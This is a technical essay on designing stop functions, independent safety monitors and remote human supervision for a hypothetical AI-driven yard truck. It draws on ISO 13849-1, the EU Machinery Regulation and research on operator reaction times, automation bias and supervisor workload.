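The stop category numbers are not a ranking. Category 0 is an uncontrolled stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that a robot arm may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in category 1 the arm keeps to the path. Some machines also coast after losing power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep everyone out of the area until the movement ends. If the truck lost power and rolled, slowing at an assumed 0.1 m/s², it would travel 20 metres before stopping. It therefore needs spring-applied brakes that are held off by power, so that they engage when power is lost.

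A stop category describes how a stop works, but a manufacturer also has to know how likely the stop is to fail. ISO 13849-1, the basic standard for safety-related machine controls, rates this on five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. The manufacturer first works out the level it needs from how severe an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm.

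An injury from the truck could be fatal. DGUV counts exposure as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, which is likely in a busy yard. The level then depends on the third question, whether a person can avoid the truck. Someone in an open yard who sees it approaching at 7 km/h can usually step aside, which gives level d. Between two rows of parked trailers there may be nowhere to go, which gives level e.

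The manufacturer then calculates the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for its design. The result depends on the lifetime of the components, the share of dangerous faults that automatic tests detect, and the structure of the circuit. The standard sorts structures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are unrelated to the stop categories. In B and 1, safety depends on the quality of the components. Category 2 adds regular tests, category 3 tolerates any single fault, and category 4 also tolerates an accumulation of undetected faults. The standard's latest edition, from 2023, keeps this scheme, and *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with circuits for each level.

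Both numbering systems can appear in one sentence. *Vertical recommendations for use* (2026), advice from notified bodies that the EU's machinery expert group endorsed in April, covers brakes on motor-driven metal presses. It starts from a controller that can cut the motor's torque at category 4 and level e, perform a category 1 stop, and monitor its own stopping performance at level d.

Failure frequencies add up along the chain from button to brake. The truck's remote stop needs a console button, a transmitter, a receiver, control logic and the brakes. The red button on the truck needs no radio, so it has fewer parts that can fail. But a designer should count only the parts needed to protect the person in danger. In a DGUV example, a large machine has 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives, and pressing any button stops every drive. The calculation includes one button, the logic and the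 three drives that endanger a person standing in the worst place.

DGUV classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which by definition needs no particular performance level. It still concludes that the standard's requirements apply to the emergency stop, because people use it when other safeguards have failed or been bypassed, and it must work then.

### Keeping the model out of the stop path

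An AI model is hard to include in this calculation. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's software chapter has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A manufacturer can rate a button, a relay and a brake, but the standard gives no specific method for rating a neural network that sometimes fails to detect people.

The more basic reason to keep the model out of the stop path is that people often press stop because the model has gone wrong. Suppose the truck's button only sent a message to the driving computer, which ran the model and commanded the brakes. If that computer froze while the truck was moving, the same fault would cause the danger and block the stop. Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation requires that faults in hardware or logic do not lead to hazardous situations. It does not explicitly require a channel separate from the AI, but it is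 hard to see how such a design could comply.

The remedy starts with wiring the button to a safety relay or a small safety controller, which cuts the drive torque and lets the spring brakes close. The driving computer receives a signal when someone presses the button, so that it can record the event and stop planning a route, but it cannot delay or cancel the stop.

An independent button still depends on someone pressing it, so the next step is a simple monitor that can overrule the model. On the truck, this could be a laser scanner and a wheel-speed sensor connected to the safety controller. The controller continually works out how far the truck would travel before stopping:

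stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the truck travels 0.4 metres before it starts braking and another 1 metre before it stops, or 1.4 metres in all. If the scanner detects anything in the truck's path closer than that plus a margin, the controller brakes, whatever the model has commanded. The monitor doesn't have to classify the object as a person or a pallet. Engineers can test a rule this short far more thoroughly than the model.

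The monitor should be able to apply the brakes but not release them or accelerate. If the monitor, the model and the supervisor disagree, the command to brake should win. Section 3.3 requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself even when someone orders actions remotely, so a supervisor who presses "start" must not be able to drive the truck into a pedestrian the scanner has detected.

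Two channels can still fail together. The same mud could cover the camera and the scanner, and both channels use the same brakes. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires measures against common causes such as dirt, overheating and short circuits in categories 2 to 4, and a design must score at least 65 of 100 points for these measures. The European Commission recommends using different technologies for the duplicate parts, and requires some means of detecting a fault when a duplicate part keeps the function going, since the truck might otherwise run on one working channel for months unnoticed.

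A simple monitor will sometimes stop the truck when the model is right to keep going, for example if a loose tarpaulin flaps in front of the scanner. False stops tempt operators to bypass the scanner, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions. For the truck, that might mean a narrower scanning field at low speed, which the formula allows because the stopping distance falls from 1.4 metres to 0.45 metres at 1 m/s.

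Section 1.2.3 generally requires a person to operate a start control to restart a machine after any stoppage, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The truck may therefore drive on once a pedestrian it braked for has walked away. After an emergency stop, someone must first release the button and then give a separate start command. DGUV adds that a manual reset must respond to a monitored change in the signal, so a taped-down reset button does not work. Remote resets need particular care because a supervisor may not see a mechanic crouching behind the trailer.

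### Controllability, handovers and learning machines

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200, gives a general vocabulary for stopping and overriding AI systems. Controllability means that a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, can intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must present its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A truck that obeys stop commands but doesn't report whether it has stopped meets only the second condition.

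TS 8200 treats the AI and the equipment that controls it as two separate systems, which is consistent with the argument for an independent stop channel. It defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The truck with the frozen computer would be in that state if its only stop button depended on that computer.

A transfer of control changes who holds the control points, which are the switches, functions or receivers through which someone can act on the system. One controller releases them and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer itself does not change what the machine does. For example, a yard worker with a handheld remote control might take over a truck from a supervisor in the control room. If the supervisor releases control before the worker has confirmed, nobody controls the truck,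 so it should stand still during the handover. The Machinery Regulation requires that the use of one control position prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. The supervisor can therefore still stop the truck after handing it over.

TS 8200 is less helpful about failed stops. It suggests that a system that fails to reach its intended state can revert to its original state and try again. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring program, but reverting would keep the truck moving. If the truck does not slow down as expected, it should use a stronger measure, such as cutting the power and applying the spring brakes.

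Section 1.2.1 also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour, such as one that keeps learning after sale, to maintain its inherent safety. The European Union does not define "correct". A stop button alone is probably not enough, because a truck that has learned a dangerous habit will repeat it after the restart. The rule makes more sense if it also covers removing what the machine has learned, such as by restoring the last model that the maker approved. Since "at all times" has no exception for lost connections, a technician should be able to make the correction at the truck itself.

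The same section forbids changes to settings or rules, including those a machine makes while learning, if they could lead to hazardous situations. The truck may learn a quicker route to the loading dock but not to brake later. The rule on correcting self-evolving machines arguably does not apply if the maker froze the model before sale. No official interpretation is available yet because the Commission's editors have not agreed on the part of the new guide that covers AI safety functions.

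### When standing still is dangerous

Standing still is the safe state for most machines, but not all. If only pump pressure supports a lifting arm that is holding up the front of a trailer, a category 0 stop lets the trailer sink onto whatever is underneath. Section 4.1.2.6 of Annex III therefore requires that loads cannot creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly, even if the power fails. Solutions include a valve directly on the cylinder that traps the fluid and an extra mechanical brake. The European Commission also accepts keeping some components powered after the stop, but that state is safe only while the power lasts.

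If the load has already come down on someone's foot, holding it still is wrong. The Regulation allows for this by requiring an emergency stop to trigger or permit "safeguard movements" where necessary. The Commission gives the example of opening the point where a machine has trapped part of an operator's body. It also mentions functions that should keep running for safety, such as cooling or dust extraction.

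Suppose the truck stops across the only exit from a warehouse during a fire. It will not run anyone over, but people cannot get out. If it drives on by itself, it may hit people running for the exit. It is better for the truck to stop first and move clear once someone has confirmed that the way is free. The supervisor could then use their power to move the truck to a safe position, provided that the link and brakes work and the supervisor isn't busy with the fire.

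Changing the truck's route would reduce the problem more reliably. The truck could wait before the exit until there is room on the far side. At 2 m/s, a 16-metre truck and trailer would take nine seconds to cross a two-metre-wide exit (both dimensions are assumed), and only a stop during that time could block it. The yard could also keep trucks away from the exit altogether. This follows the order of priority in section 1.1.2, which puts eliminating hazards ahead of protective measures and warnings.

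These cases suggest a procedure for choosing a safe state:

1. Redesign the machine or its surroundings, where possible, so that a standstill without power is safe.
2. List the machine's functions separately, because driving may have to stop while the lifting arm holds its load and the warning lights stay on.
3. For each function and situation, compare the harm that could follow from carrying on, stopping at once, and stopping after a short movement.
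4. Reject any state that depends on a part that may have failed. A truck cannot steer itself to a parking bay if it is stopping because its model has crashed.
5. Check how long the state stays safe, and what people will need to do next, such as freeing someone or towing the machine away.
6. Specify the trigger, the permitted response time, the behaviour if energy fails, a fallback and the conditions for restarting.

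The last step is mostly based on the specification that DGUV describes for the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. A manufacturer will sometimes lack the information for the comparison, for instance because the machine cannot detect whether someone is under the load. ISO/IEC sensibly treats uncertain states as unsafe by default, so the machine should act as if someone is there.

The procedure leads to different safe states for different devices. Closing a valve may contain a burst water main but leave the fire hydrants dry, so it might be better for the water-network controller to hold the valve in its last position and call an engineer. Stopping an insulin pump interrupts treatment, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, so road vehicles need minimal risk manoeuvres.

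### A stop design for the truck

For driving in the yard, a standstill with the spring brakes applied is the right default safe state. It needs no power, network or model, and at 2 m/s the truck can stop within about a metre and a half. A plausible design, again hypothetical, would handle the main events as follows.

| Event | Response | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects a person | Category 2 stop | Automatic, once the path is clear |
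| The monitor finds an object too close | Category 1 stop | Supervisor, after checking why the model did not brake |
| The supervisor presses stop | Category 1 stop | Supervisor, after viewing the area |
| Someone presses the red button on the truck | Category 1 stop that stays in force | Someone releases the button at the truck, then a separate start command |
| The driving computer freezes | The safety controller brakes and cuts the power | Technician, after repair |
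| The truck slows less than expected | Power cut at once, spring brakes on | Technician, after repair |

The lifting arm needs its own entry because it should hold its load in all these events. Link loss also triggers an automatic stop, but how soon it should do so depends on the connection.

The default works least well at the warehouse exit. If someone presses the red button while the truck is crossing and the wireless link is down, the supervisor cannot move it. The maker should therefore provide a local control that moves the truck at a crawl only while someone holds it down, and a way to release the brakes for towing if the drive has failed. The yard operator needs someone on every shift who knows how to use both.

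## Whether a supervisor can notice a fault and act in time

The supervisor in the control room can order the truck to stop at any moment. The order prevents an accident only if the supervisor notices the danger and the truck stops before reaching it.

### The time budget

The onboard monitor's stopping-distance formula also works for a person, provided that the reaction time includes every delay between the danger appearing and the brakes acting. With the monitor's reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the truck stops within 1.4 metres. The remote route has four assumed delays: 0.3 seconds for the video to reach the control room, 2.0 seconds for the supervisor to notice the danger and press the button, 0.2 seconds for the command to travel back, and 0.2 seconds for the truck's controls to react. In those 2.7 seconds the truck rolls 5.4 metres, and it needs another metre to brake, so it stops after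 6.4 metres. Stronger brakes would barely help, since they can only shorten that last metre.

Designers can also turn the formula round to find out how much time a hazard leaves for the person:

time for the supervisor = (distance to hazard − braking distance) ÷ speed − technical delays

The technical delays here are the 0.7 seconds for video, command and controls.

| Assumed situation | Time for the supervisor |
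|---|---|
| Person steps out 3 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s | 0.3 s |
| Person steps out 3 m ahead, truck at 1 m/s | 2.05 s |
| Obstacle visible 10 m ahead, truck at 2 m/s | 3.8 s |

Nobody could react in 0.3 seconds, but halving the speed gives the supervisor just enough time, with five centimetres to spare. Remote supervision therefore suits hazards that develop slowly, such as a truck heading for a closed aisle, while the onboard system has to deal with sudden ones, such as someone stepping out from behind a trailer.

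Technical delays can also be longer than assumed. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports measurements from about 250 seconds of remote driving over a 5G network. The delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds, and the engineers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. If the truck's command and controls took 750 milliseconds, its stopping distance would grow by 0.7 metres, to 7.1 metres.

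### How long people take to respond

Most of the evidence on how long people take to respond comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

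A 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review draws on, covered 520 takeover cases from the literature. Average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Four manufacturers recorded another 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers in those cars may have been watching the road, while many simulator participants were reading or talking on the phone.

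Dense traffic also slows takeover. When Körber and colleagues tested young drivers with no other task, they took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. This suggests that a supervisor will respond more slowly when the yard is busy.

A manufacturer who plans around the average takeover time also leaves out the slowest supervisors, who are the most likely to act too late. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically skewed, so a fair number of people need much longer than the mean. In one of the experiments they list, by Melcher and colleagues, the median was 3.5 seconds but the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds. If the truck's supervisor took that long, the truck would travel 15.8 metres.

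Completing a manoeuvre safely also takes time after the first input. The studies in the review recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead, and Liang and colleagues calculate that this leaves an average of 6 seconds on top of the takeover time. The truck's supervisor needs less time, because pressing a stop button is simpler than steering round an obstacle at 100 km/h. In the survey behind *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of remote drivers described braking by pedal as challenging, mainly because they get little physical feedback and find distance and speed hard to judge. A button that triggers a fixed braking profile avoids that problem.

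In the experiment most similar to the yard case, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, timed remote drivers responsible for a real 40-tonne driverless truck on a logistics route in north-east England, with a safety driver in the cab. According to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024), the route follows private roads between a logistics company and a Nissan factory, and one remote driver is expected to oversee several trucks. Each participant completed two conditions, one watching the truck continuously and one reading on a tablet until the system sent a help request.

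| Average time from the system's request | Watching | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First movement or spoken response | 2.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Go or no-go decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |

The reading task added 5.3 seconds to the first response but only 4.2 seconds to the decision, which suggests that most of the delay comes from returning to the task. Part of the delay was the time people needed to put the tablet down. The averages are rough because few fully trained remote drivers existed for Li and colleagues to test, but they still make the assumed two seconds look optimistic. The yard truck would need 8.2 metres to stop if the first response took 2.9 seconds, and 18.8 metres if it took 8.2 seconds.

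Experiments probably overstate human performance, because participants know that something is about to happen. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person completed nine takeovers in a simulator, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had taken control. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over while a countdown ran on the screen. A yard supervisor may go weeks without seeing a dangerous fault and will have no countdown when one occurs.

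### Spotting a fault without an alert

In all these experiments, the vehicle sent a request for help. If the truck's detector misses a pedestrian, the truck sends no request, so the supervisor has to notice one wrong decision among hundreds of right ones.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. The supervisor's decision has four possible outcomes. When the system is wrong, the supervisor can intervene (a hit) or fail to (a miss). When the system is right, the supervisor can intervene (a false alarm) or leave it alone (a correct rejection).

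Two numbers then describe the supervisor. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell right decisions from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate, FA the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

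d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Suppose the truck makes 1,000 driving decisions a day and one of them is wrong. A supervisor who catches 70% of wrong decisions and needlessly intervenes in 2% of correct ones will, on average, catch 0.7 errors a day and intervene needlessly about 20 times, so only about 3% of the interventions are justified.

This supervisor's sensitivity is about 2.6. At the same sensitivity, the person can become more cautious or more relaxed, but every gain in hits costs false alarms:

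| Willingness to intervene | Hit rate | Needless interventions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 1 |
| Medium | 70% | 20 |
| High | 90% | 97 |

Twenty needless stops may be acceptable. The medium setting causes about 29 needless stops for each error caught, which is easy to justify if the error would have crushed someone but hard to justify if it would have scratched a pallet. Moving from medium to high is much harder to justify, since it adds nearly 400 needless stops for each additional error caught.

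People in the yard may not tolerate even 20 needless interventions. Drivers have to wait, colleagues complain, and the supervisor learns that almost every intervention was a mistake. The supervisor then naturally waits for more evidence before acting, which lowers the hit rate towards 30%. Telling supervisors to be more vigilant mostly moves them to another row of this table, where they catch more faults but also intervene needlessly more often.

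The operator can improve both columns at once only by raising sensitivity, for example with a second sensor that highlights objects the model has missed. Poor video lowers sensitivity. In a user study, Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues found that image quality significantly affected how well remote operators performed (*Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*), and systems reduce that quality when coverage is weak. A supervisor who looks longer will judge better, but a correct decision that comes after 6.4 metres of travel may count as a miss.

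A supervisor's hit rate is hard to measure because real errors are rare. An employer could stage some in a simulator, but catching two out of two does not establish a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which gives 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. The test also needs to include unusual but harmless situations. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* puts it, a test that counts only hits "rewards suspicion", because someone who stopped the truck every time would get full marks.

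### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias lowers the hit rate for a different reason, which is that the supervisor accepts the system's output without checking it enough. The best available figure comes from a medical experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), cited by Bauer, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether they did worse with the AI than without it. But many of the errors made with AI assistance were of the kind a human check is supposed to prevent.

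An experiment at Coventry University resembles the yard more closely. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch videos from simulated driverless cars in four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven or nine cars. The cars stopped repeatedly, for traffic lights, passengers or no stated reason, and the participants had to decide which ones needed a standby driver. Each car displayed a timer and a short message about why it had stopped. After a car had been stationary for ten seconds, the border of its video usually turned amber, which participants understood to mean the stop was probably temporary.

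When the experimenters left out the amber border, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. The experimenters had expected people to overlook more cars that needed help. The increase in interventions means that the border had been reassuring people, sometimes wrongly. That is close to automation bias, although Bogg and Birrell mainly interpret the result as evidence that people feel pressure to act, which the border relieves. People also became more likely to intervene needlessly the longer a car stood still.

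The text messages had the strongest influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when a message requested help, and held back 94% of the time when none did. The supervisors therefore mostly repeated the car's own assessment, which is efficient when that assessment is right but adds little protection when it is wrong.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should confirm when it is working as expected and send nothing when it is uncertain, so that a missing confirmation prompts the supervisor to look more closely. This would help when a truck can detect its own uncertainty. But if the truck misclassifies a crouching mechanic as a tyre with high confidence, it would still send the confirmation, and the supervisor could fail to intervene. A safer design would base the confirmation on an independent check, such as whether the laser scanner's readings match the model's output.

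The AI Act's awareness clause does not ensure that supervisors avoid automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias arises at the deployer's workplace and has causes in design and working conditions that awareness does not remove. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, since proving that someone relied too much on an AI system requires knowing the right answer. That is a serious obstacle in hiring or welfare decisions but a smaller one for the truck, because camera recordings can usually show whether someone was in its path. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on the bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable, which would work well for machines.

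### Long watches and the machinery rules

Attention also fades when nothing happens. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

The evidence on supervisors of driverless vehicles is weaker. Koopman warns in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that complacency slows a remote safety driver's reaction after a long period of inactivity, but this is expert judgement without data. The Coventry trials could not test this, because they lasted only 15 minutes and kept people busy. Each car presented a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, so someone watching five cars faced one about every two minutes. A yard supervisor on an eight-hour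 shift has a far duller job, and Mackworth's result suggests a lower hit rate by the end of the shift.

Under section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must reduce the operator's fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The Regulation's definition of an operator includes someone who operates or moves the machine, which fits a supervisor who can start the truck and send it to a safe position.

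Manufacturers only have to take the principle into account, so it does not prohibit monitoring jobs. But it makes the common practice of having a person watch a wall of screens for a whole shift hard to defend as a way to meet the oversight duty. A truck maker could instead have the system alert the supervisor at particular moments, such as when a truck crosses a pedestrian route, and use the instructions to limit how long each watch lasts. Alerts only cover faults that a sensor or rule can recognise. Short watches with varied work and occasional staged faults would help supervisors notice the others.

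Section 1.1.6 also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate their planned actions to operators, where relevant, in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". A truck whose model the maker froze before sale may fall outside this rule, for the same reason that its classification is uncertain. The maker would still do well to follow it, because advance notice gives the supervisor more time to act. If the truck announces ten seconds ahead that it will cross an aisle, the supervisor can check the camera and object to the move while the truck travels 20 metres. Without the announcement, the supervisor may not notice a problem until the truck is already in the aisle.

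Section 1.2.1 adds a stricter rule that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. It is highly foreseeable that a tired supervisor will overlook something, so a truck that is safe only while the supervisor pays attention would struggle to comply, however good the control room is.

### One supervisor, many trucks

Remote supervision saves money only if one person can supervise several machines. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that some business models are based on one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. They argue that remote operation differs fundamentally from driving, and that delays and divided attention make it harder to intervene in time.

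Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to 12. In the Coventry experiment, one person watched the vehicles and another dealt with any that got stuck. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the first paper on that experiment, Bogg and Birrell report that people monitored best with five to seven vehicles and understood the situation best with five. With only three, some micromanaged and called for help when it wasn't needed.

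According to the paper's abstract, people coped with temporary surges of up to nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance, whereas Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. The abstract is the better guide, but neither supports having one person monitor nine vehicles for a whole shift.

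The university also reports an average response time of 13 seconds. This shows how slowly people decide whether to help, but it should not be used in the truck's stopping formula, because the cars were already standing still and participants often waited to see whether they would move off. The delay did no harm with a stationary car, but a moving truck would travel 26 metres in that time.

If the supervisor also has to help trucks that ask for it, requests start to queue. Suppose each truck asks for help twice an hour and each request takes two minutes on average, with random arrivals and random service times. For a single supervisor, the average wait is:

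average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average service time

Six trucks make 12 requests an hour, which take the supervisor a total of 24 minutes to handle, so the supervisor is busy 40% of the time and a request waits 1.3 minutes on average. With twelve trucks, the workload doubles and the average wait becomes six times as long.

| Trucks | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 1.3 min |
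| 12 | 80% | 8 min |
| 14 | 93% | 28 min |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The formula overstates the wait in a small yard because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many trucks are already waiting. A truck that is stopped and waiting for help doesn't usually run into a second problem. If trucks make requests only while they are working, the average wait is about 0.8 minutes with six trucks, 2.8 with 12 and 3.9 with 14, so it still more than triples between six and 12.

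Trucks wait less for a supervisor when supervisors share the whole fleet than when each is assigned part of it. Erlang C, a formula that call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of 23 seconds when two supervisors share 12 trucks. If each looks after a separate group of six, the average is 1.3 minutes, because one can be idle while the other has a queue. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recommends the same formula for estimating how many remote operators a fleet of road vehicles needs, and notes that no jurisdiction required one operator per vehicle. But in the freight simulation in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), fewer operators per vehicle meant longer waits, which made the logistics system inefficient.

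The weakest assumption is that requests arrive at random. A wireless failure or sudden snowfall could stop every truck at once, just as a power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of requests from Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025. If all 12 trucks asked for help at once and each took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be 11 minutes and the last truck would wait 22. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models such surges for driverless taxis and finds that, even with the largest batches it considers, a fleet of 1,000 needs no more operators than vehicles. A yard with a dozen trucks cannot spread a surge over hundreds of staff, so it needs trucks that can wait safely and a rule for which to help first.

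An eight-minute wait only delays a truck that is parked safely. The greater danger is to the trucks still moving, because nobody watches them during the two minutes the supervisor spends helping another truck. With six trucks, the supervisor is free to watch only 60% of the time, so a supervisor who catches 70% of faults while watching and none while busy would catch 42% overall. With 12 trucks, the simple queue formula puts this at 14%. Separating the jobs of watching and helping, as in the Coventry experiment, would avoid this loss.

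The queue also sets the supervisor's pace, although manufacturers are supposed to avoid a "machine-determined work rate" under section 1.1.6. A manufacturer who states a maximum number of trucks per supervisor in the instructions should therefore calculate it for a busy hour, not an average one.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

These limits raise the question of whether the law should rely on human oversight at all. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

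1. Policies require people to oversee algorithms because the algorithms make mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The requirement nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. It also moves the blame for failures from those who chose the algorithm to the people on the front line.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit the case to public review before going ahead.

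The second step depends on evidence, and the truck example supports it for fast hazards, because no supervisor can stop the truck in time for a pedestrian who appears three metres ahead. The third step describes a real temptation. A manufacturer with a mediocre detector might present the control room as the remedy, and the sight of someone at a screen might reassure a customer. After an accident, the video would show the pedestrian clearly, and an investigator watching it could easily blame the supervisor for failing to react.

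One reply is that European product law doesn't let oversight replace safe design, since both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation put safe design first and rely on human intervention mainly for the risks that remain. This answers much of the third step in principle, but it works in practice only if whoever assesses the truck doesn't count the supervisor as a safeguard against hazards that no person could handle.

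Others accept that oversight often fails and want to define it more strictly. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human involvement as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) draws on law and psychology to work out what makes oversight effective. It treats oversight as something to design, including the technology, the choice and training of the overseer, and the working conditions. On this view, a supervisor may fail because the job was badly designed. That is persuasive for fatigue and workload, which an employer can change, but no job design can bring a person's reaction time down to 0.3 seconds.

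In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) fear that auditors will use checklists to confirm that a stop button exists and that the supervisor attended a course, without learning whether either prevents harm. They propose studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers count how many errors the overseers detect and correct. They concede that such studies are expensive and that results from one setting may not transfer to another, and suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear answer.

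This last reply is close to Green's point, since it also requires evidence that oversight works. They differ on what to do when that evidence is poor. Green's position implies that the buyer should then reconsider using the system. But the truck's maker can first lower its speed, fence off the pedestrian routes or improve the detector until the truck is acceptably safe with nobody watching. If none of that is enough, Green's conclusion holds and the yard should not use the truck.

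Green's objection is weakest for hazards that build up over minutes or days. A supervisor who is too slow to prevent one near miss can still take the truck out of service before the next, and with time to think may notice a pattern that no sensor was designed to detect. The truck maker's risk assessment should group hazards by how much time they leave a supervisor to act. For anything that appears within 6.4 metres, it should assume that nobody intervenes. For slower hazards, it should use the share that real supervisors noticed in tests at the end of a shift.

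## Oversight when the connection is weak or lost

When the link is working, the truck travels 6.4 metres before its supervisor can bring it to a stop. If the link drops, the supervisor cannot stop the truck and may not notice the loss, because a frozen picture of an empty aisle looks much like a live one. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how long the truck must be able to operate safely without its supervisor.

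### What the connection carries

A link can carry four kinds of traffic, and oversight doesn't need all of them in real time.

| Traffic | How soon it is needed | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information to the overseer, such as alerts and video | Within about a second, if the overseer is expected to act on it | The device relies on its own safety functions |
| Commands to the device | At once for a stop; a start can wait | The device stops after a set time and ignores old start commands |
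| Model updates | Usually within days | The device keeps its last approved model |
| Records | By the next review | The device stores them until it reconnects |

The network should send stop commands and alerts before other data, especially when the link is weak. Uploading a day of camera recordings while a truck is driving could delay a stop command, so the truck can upload them while charging instead.

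Updates can also wait, except for notices that withdraw an unsafe model. If the maker discovers that a model overlooks people in low sun, a truck that is offline will keep using that model because the notice can't reach it. The maker can limit this risk by preventing each truck from starting a shift if it hasn't checked for notices in, say, three days.

Keeping a machine under oversight when its connection is weak or lost may be a legal requirement as well as good practice, because the machinery rule says machines with self-evolving behaviour must be correctable "at all times". CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a set of answers from a webinar by the European standards body, suggests treating a safety function as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react. That could include a neural network that the maker froze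 before sale. But the webinar answer is informal, and one participant objected that a rule about predictability should use that word.

### What the machinery rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with connections in five sections of Annex III, which do not all apply to the same machines.

| Section | Machines covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 | Any with wireless control | A failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation |
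| 1.2.6 | Any | An interruption or fluctuation of the power supply or network connection, or its return, must not lead to hazardous situations |
| 3.2.4 | Autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant" | The machine must have a supervisory function and must not be able to operate while that function is inactive |
| 3.3 | Autonomous mobile machines | The control system must perform the safety functions by itself |
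| 3.3.3 | Remote-controlled mobile machines | The machine must stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time |

The old Machinery Directive required a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically whenever it no longer received correct signals. The new Section 1.2.1 prescribes only the result, so a machine that is safer in motion may keep moving. Stopping will usually still be the right response for the yard truck.

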